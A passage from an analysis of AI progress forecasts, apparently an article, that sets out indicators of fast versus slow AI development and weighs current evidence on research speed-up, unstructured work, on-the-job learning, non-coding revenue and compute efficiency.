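| Speed-up of AI research | Outside investigators find it growing at several labs | It levels off while researchers use ever more AI |
| Long, unstructured tasks | Experts accept most AI work on projects that take a person weeks | They keep rejecting it while scores on checkable tasks rise |
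| Learning within a job | An agent gets steadily faster and better at one job over months | It needs as much help in month twelve as in month one |
| Revenue beyond coding | Other professions pay for finished work on the scale programmers do | Growth fades once most programmers have subscribed |
| Progress per unit of computing | The computing needed for a fixed result falls faster each year | Efficiency gains slow when growth in computing slows |

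METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best evidence on the first, but it covers only one company for one year. OpenAI has not published a comparable measurement. Epoch AI's figures show that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents is growing fast, but they don't measure how much the researchers gain from it. For example, a researcher who runs ten agents on the same problem and discards nine of the answers has used ten times as much AI to get one result.

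Evidence on how well AI does unstructured work is mixed. METR's staff would not use any of the AI tests that models designed for them, and the best agent completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, so its results can't show whether a model would choose well between research directions that take a year to produce results.

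There is no standard measure of how well AI learns on the job. Kokotajlo thinks researchers have overcome most of AI's supposed limits, and that the two most plausible ones left are its difficulty learning on the job and its need for large amounts of data. The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's improvement at short, unfamiliar puzzles. An employer could run a better test by giving one agent the same monthly task for a year, without retraining the model, and recording how much correction each month's work needed.

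Revenue beyond coding is growing from a small base. Among Ramp's customers, customer service's share of AI spending has risen quickly, but engineering still accounted for 72% in October 2026. If other departments catch up, that would be evidence that AI is becoming useful for more kinds of work, though it could also mean that companies are giving existing tools to more staff. Purchase records would be more informative if they separated employee subscriptions from payments for completed work.

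Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in progress per unit of computing is too uncertain to rule out either a slowdown or an acceleration. Some recent gains may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the faster growth in horizons to developers shifting computing into reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizable part of their budgets. The horizon was still growing about tenfold a year in METR's November 2026 results. If it keeps growing that fast after the shift is complete, better algorithms would be a more likely explanation, and short timelines would have stronger support.
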